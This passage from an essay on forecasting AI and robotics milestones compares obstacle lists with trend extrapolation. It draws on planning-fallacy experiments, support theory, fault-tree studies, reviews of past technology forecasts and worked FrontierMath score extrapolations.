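### Does passing a test remove the obstacle?

In mathematics, high scores have coincided with real achievements. FrontierMath's problems have known answers, so a perfect score wouldn't prove that AI can do original research. But the AI-written proofs that Genewein and colleagues list are original research, if they hold up.

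Programming tests differ more from the job, because a contest problem comes with a precise description and automatic tests. OpenAI's agents still couldn't complete most of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026, a month after Astra's near-perfect scores on other tests. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a system could learn a job either.

Robots that passed Holson's test still faced most of the obstacle he had named. He had written that robots would need new techniques to become "general purpose and useful", but his rules required only one success by a robot trained for the task. A stricter rule, such as nine successes in ten attempts in a home the robot had never seen, would have better measured what he wanted to know and would probably have made his dates more accurate.

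Brooks told Scientific American that people who see a machine do one thing well wrongly assume it has a human's general competence. Holson made almost the opposite mistake when he expected robots to need touch and nimble fingers for these chores because people use them. Both mistakes come from using the human body to judge what will be difficult for a machine.

### What happens when people list what could go wrong

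Psychologists have tested whether listing obstacles makes predictions more accurate in controlled conditions, mostly with people predicting when they would finish their own work. People usually expect to finish earlier than they do, even when they know that similar work has taken longer in the past. This error is known as the planning fallacy.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as well as possible and if everything went as badly as possible.

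| | Average days to finish |
|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 |
| Realistic prediction | 33.9 |
| If everything went badly | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Fewer than a third of the students finished by the date they had considered realistic. Even when told to imagine the worst, they predicted dates that were a week too early on average.

Imagining specific problems doesn't seem to help much either. In *Cognitive and Motivational Factors Influencing Time Prediction* (Byram, 1997), people estimated how long they would need to assemble a computer stand. Some listed possible surprises first, and others divided the job into parts, but neither exercise made the estimates noticeably more accurate.

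Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues asked people to write out pessimistic scenarios for their own projects (*People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times*, 2000). People ignored these scenarios when predicting how long the projects would take, whether or not they found them plausible. They took pessimistic scenarios more seriously when predicting someone else's work.

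Listing steps has worked better in some experiments. Kruger and Evans (2004), in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, asked some people to list the parts of a task before estimating how long it would take. The tasks included holiday shopping, getting ready for a date, formatting a document and preparing food. Their estimates were longer and generally more accurate than those of people who considered the task as a whole, and the effect was larger for complicated tasks. That may explain why dividing up the job didn't help in Byram's experiment, since a computer stand has few parts that people would forget.

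Gating conditions are more like steps than possible problems. A possible problem is easy to dismiss because it may never happen, but a step always takes time. A forecaster who writes "an independent laboratory must test how the robot falls" has to allow time for the test, whereas she could ignore her own warning that "the robot might be unsafe".

In the most successful exercise in the study by Buehler and colleagues, students recalled when they usually finished assignments, then described how the current one could follow the same pattern. The exercise did not involve naming obstacles or steps. About 60% of these students finished by their predicted date, compared with 29% of students who made ordinary predictions. A company predicting when a robot will be ready could similarly start with how late its previous products were.

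These experiments can't be applied directly to AI forecasts. A thesis or a shopping trip involves no unsolved problems, and the person estimating the time also does the work. Buehler and colleagues found that outside observers made the opposite mistake of overestimating how long other students would take. Company heads resemble the students, and panels of outside experts are closer to the observers. If a panel's dates are already too late, a procedure that lengthens every estimate will make them worse.

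### Listing parts changes the probabilities

Obstacle lists can also distort probabilities. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge a description of an event by how much support, or evidence, comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A will happen rather than B is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Here s(A) is the support for A. When someone splits A into parts, A₁ and A₂, the support usually grows because the parts bring more evidence to mind:

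s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In one of their studies, people estimated the chance that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. When others gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of about 92%. Splitting up unnatural deaths in the same way also raised the total, from 32% to 53%, although the lower figure was already too high (the truth was about 8%).

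Suppose a forecaster has 6 units of support for a home robot arriving by 2032 and 4 for it arriving later, so she gives it a 60% chance of arriving by 2032. She then divides "later" into delays caused by problems with hands, safety and price, and finds 3 units of support for each. That makes 9 units for a delay, so her estimate falls to 6/15, or 40%, even though she has learned nothing new. If she had instead listed three ways for the robot to arrive by 2032, her estimate would have gone up.

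People also overlook what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Those who saw a version with several major causes removed should have assigned about 47%, but assigned only 14%.

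A list of obstacles can therefore make a forecaster too pessimistic about the items on it and too confident that nothing is missing. She can reduce the pessimism by describing routes to success in as much detail as the obstacles, and the overconfidence by reserving some probability for obstacles she hasn't thought of, as Lifland and Jurkovic did with their row for "other gaps".

### The record of past forecasts

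In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 dated AI predictions described earlier and found that those that had already failed looked much like those still open. This suggests that forecasters had learned little from earlier failures. The analysis didn't separate predictions that named obstacles from those that didn't, so it can't show whether naming them improves accuracy.

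A case study by Armstrong and colleagues is more informative. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI research was about to stall. He named human abilities that programs of the time lacked, such as tolerating ambiguity and telling what is essential from what isn't. Armstrong and colleagues judge that he was largely right about the methods of his day, which is impressive for an outsider disagreeing with most of the field. The obstacles he named held for decades, so his list was a good guide to the 1970s. It would have been a poor guide to the 2020s, because researchers had by then found another approach in machine learning.

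*An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared methods across a large set of old forecasts. Of the nine characteristics examined, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they were shorter-term and when they used quantitative methods, such as trend extrapolation, rather than qualitative ones.

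Expert forecasts had the largest share of predicted events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that expert judgment is best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. This fits the idea that forecasters can use knowledge of obstacles to judge whether a goal is reachable, and a measured rate of progress to date it. But forecasters probably used quantitative methods mostly for technologies that were already improving steadily, which are easier to date by any method.

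*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of panel members' reasons for their AI forecasts. As the questions resolve, researchers may be able to test directly whether forecasters who named specific obstacles were more accurate than those who relied on trends. They would have to compare answers to the same questions, since people may list more obstacles for harder ones.

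### Why trends often beat lists

Defenders of trend extrapolation have a strong case. Extrapolating old chess ratings gave the right year without a list of the problems programmers had to solve. Chipmakers got past the Red Brick Wall, and robots did most of Holson's tasks without the parts he thought they needed.

Their best argument is that a curve already includes the effect of obstacles. Every earlier stretch of progress had unsolved problems, and the slope of the curve reflects the time people took to solve or bypass them. A forecaster who extends the curve and then adds years for today's obstacles is counting them twice, unless they are harder than the old ones.

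Lists of obstacles also leave out the people working on each one. A well-known obstacle attracts money and researchers, and someone may find a way around it that the forecaster can't foresee.

FrontierMath shows how well a simple extrapolation could have done. Scores can't rise above 100%, so a common method is to assume steady growth in the odds:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A score of 5% in July 2025 gives odds of 0.053, and 38% in March 2026 gives 0.61, so the odds grew about 36% a month. Extending that rate gives a score of 79% for September 2026 and just over 90% for December. Traders in May thought a score of 90% very unlikely, and their median forecast was more than 20 points lower.

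But a straight line through the same two scores gives only 63% for September and 75% for December. The choice of curve changed the December forecast by 15 points, and both curves were too low for September. Even a successful extrapolation depends on an assumed shape of progress, which the forecaster should state.

### The conditions behind a trend

For a trend to continue, whatever produced it must also continue. Processor clock speeds rose for decades, then levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, while the number of components on a chip kept growing. A forecaster in 2000 would have seen both trends rising, and needed to know about heat to guess which one would level off. The growth of AI's time horizons similarly depends on growth in computing, which may slow after 2028.

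Running robots are a more extreme example. If their best time over 100 metres kept falling by the same proportion each year as it did between the 2025 and 2026 games, it would drop from 8.86 seconds to about 3.9 in 2027 and 1.7 in 2028, an average speed of more than 200 kilometres an hour. Two measurements don't make a reliable trend, and friction and leg strength will stop this one long before then.

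The milestone also has to be a point on the measured curve. Even a perfect trend line for FrontierMath scores predicts only those scores. To predict that "AI does most mathematical research", the forecaster needs another argument about what the test leaves out, and for that she again needs a list of conditions.

A trend deserves more weight when forecasters have many measurements on an unchanged test, the milestone is a score on that test, and the resources behind the trend can keep growing until the predicted date. The time until that date should also be short compared with the length of the record. With ten years of steady data, a two-year extrapolation is usually safer than an expert's feeling that the next step is hard.

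Obstacles deserve more weight when there is no series of past measurements to extrapolate, when the forecaster can name a resource that will run out or a physical limit that progress will reach, or when the milestone requires something nobody has measured. For example, five more years of gains in robots' sprinting speed would be almost no help in predicting when a home robot could tidy a kitchen.

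A forecaster can combine both methods by taking her median date from the trend and moving it only for obstacles that researchers didn't have to overcome earlier. In May 2026 she might have given AI a good chance of scoring 90% on FrontierMath by December, because no obvious shortage was likely to slow progress over those seven months. For the home robot, she would have to start with the conditions and replace her guesses with measured rates as researchers publish them.
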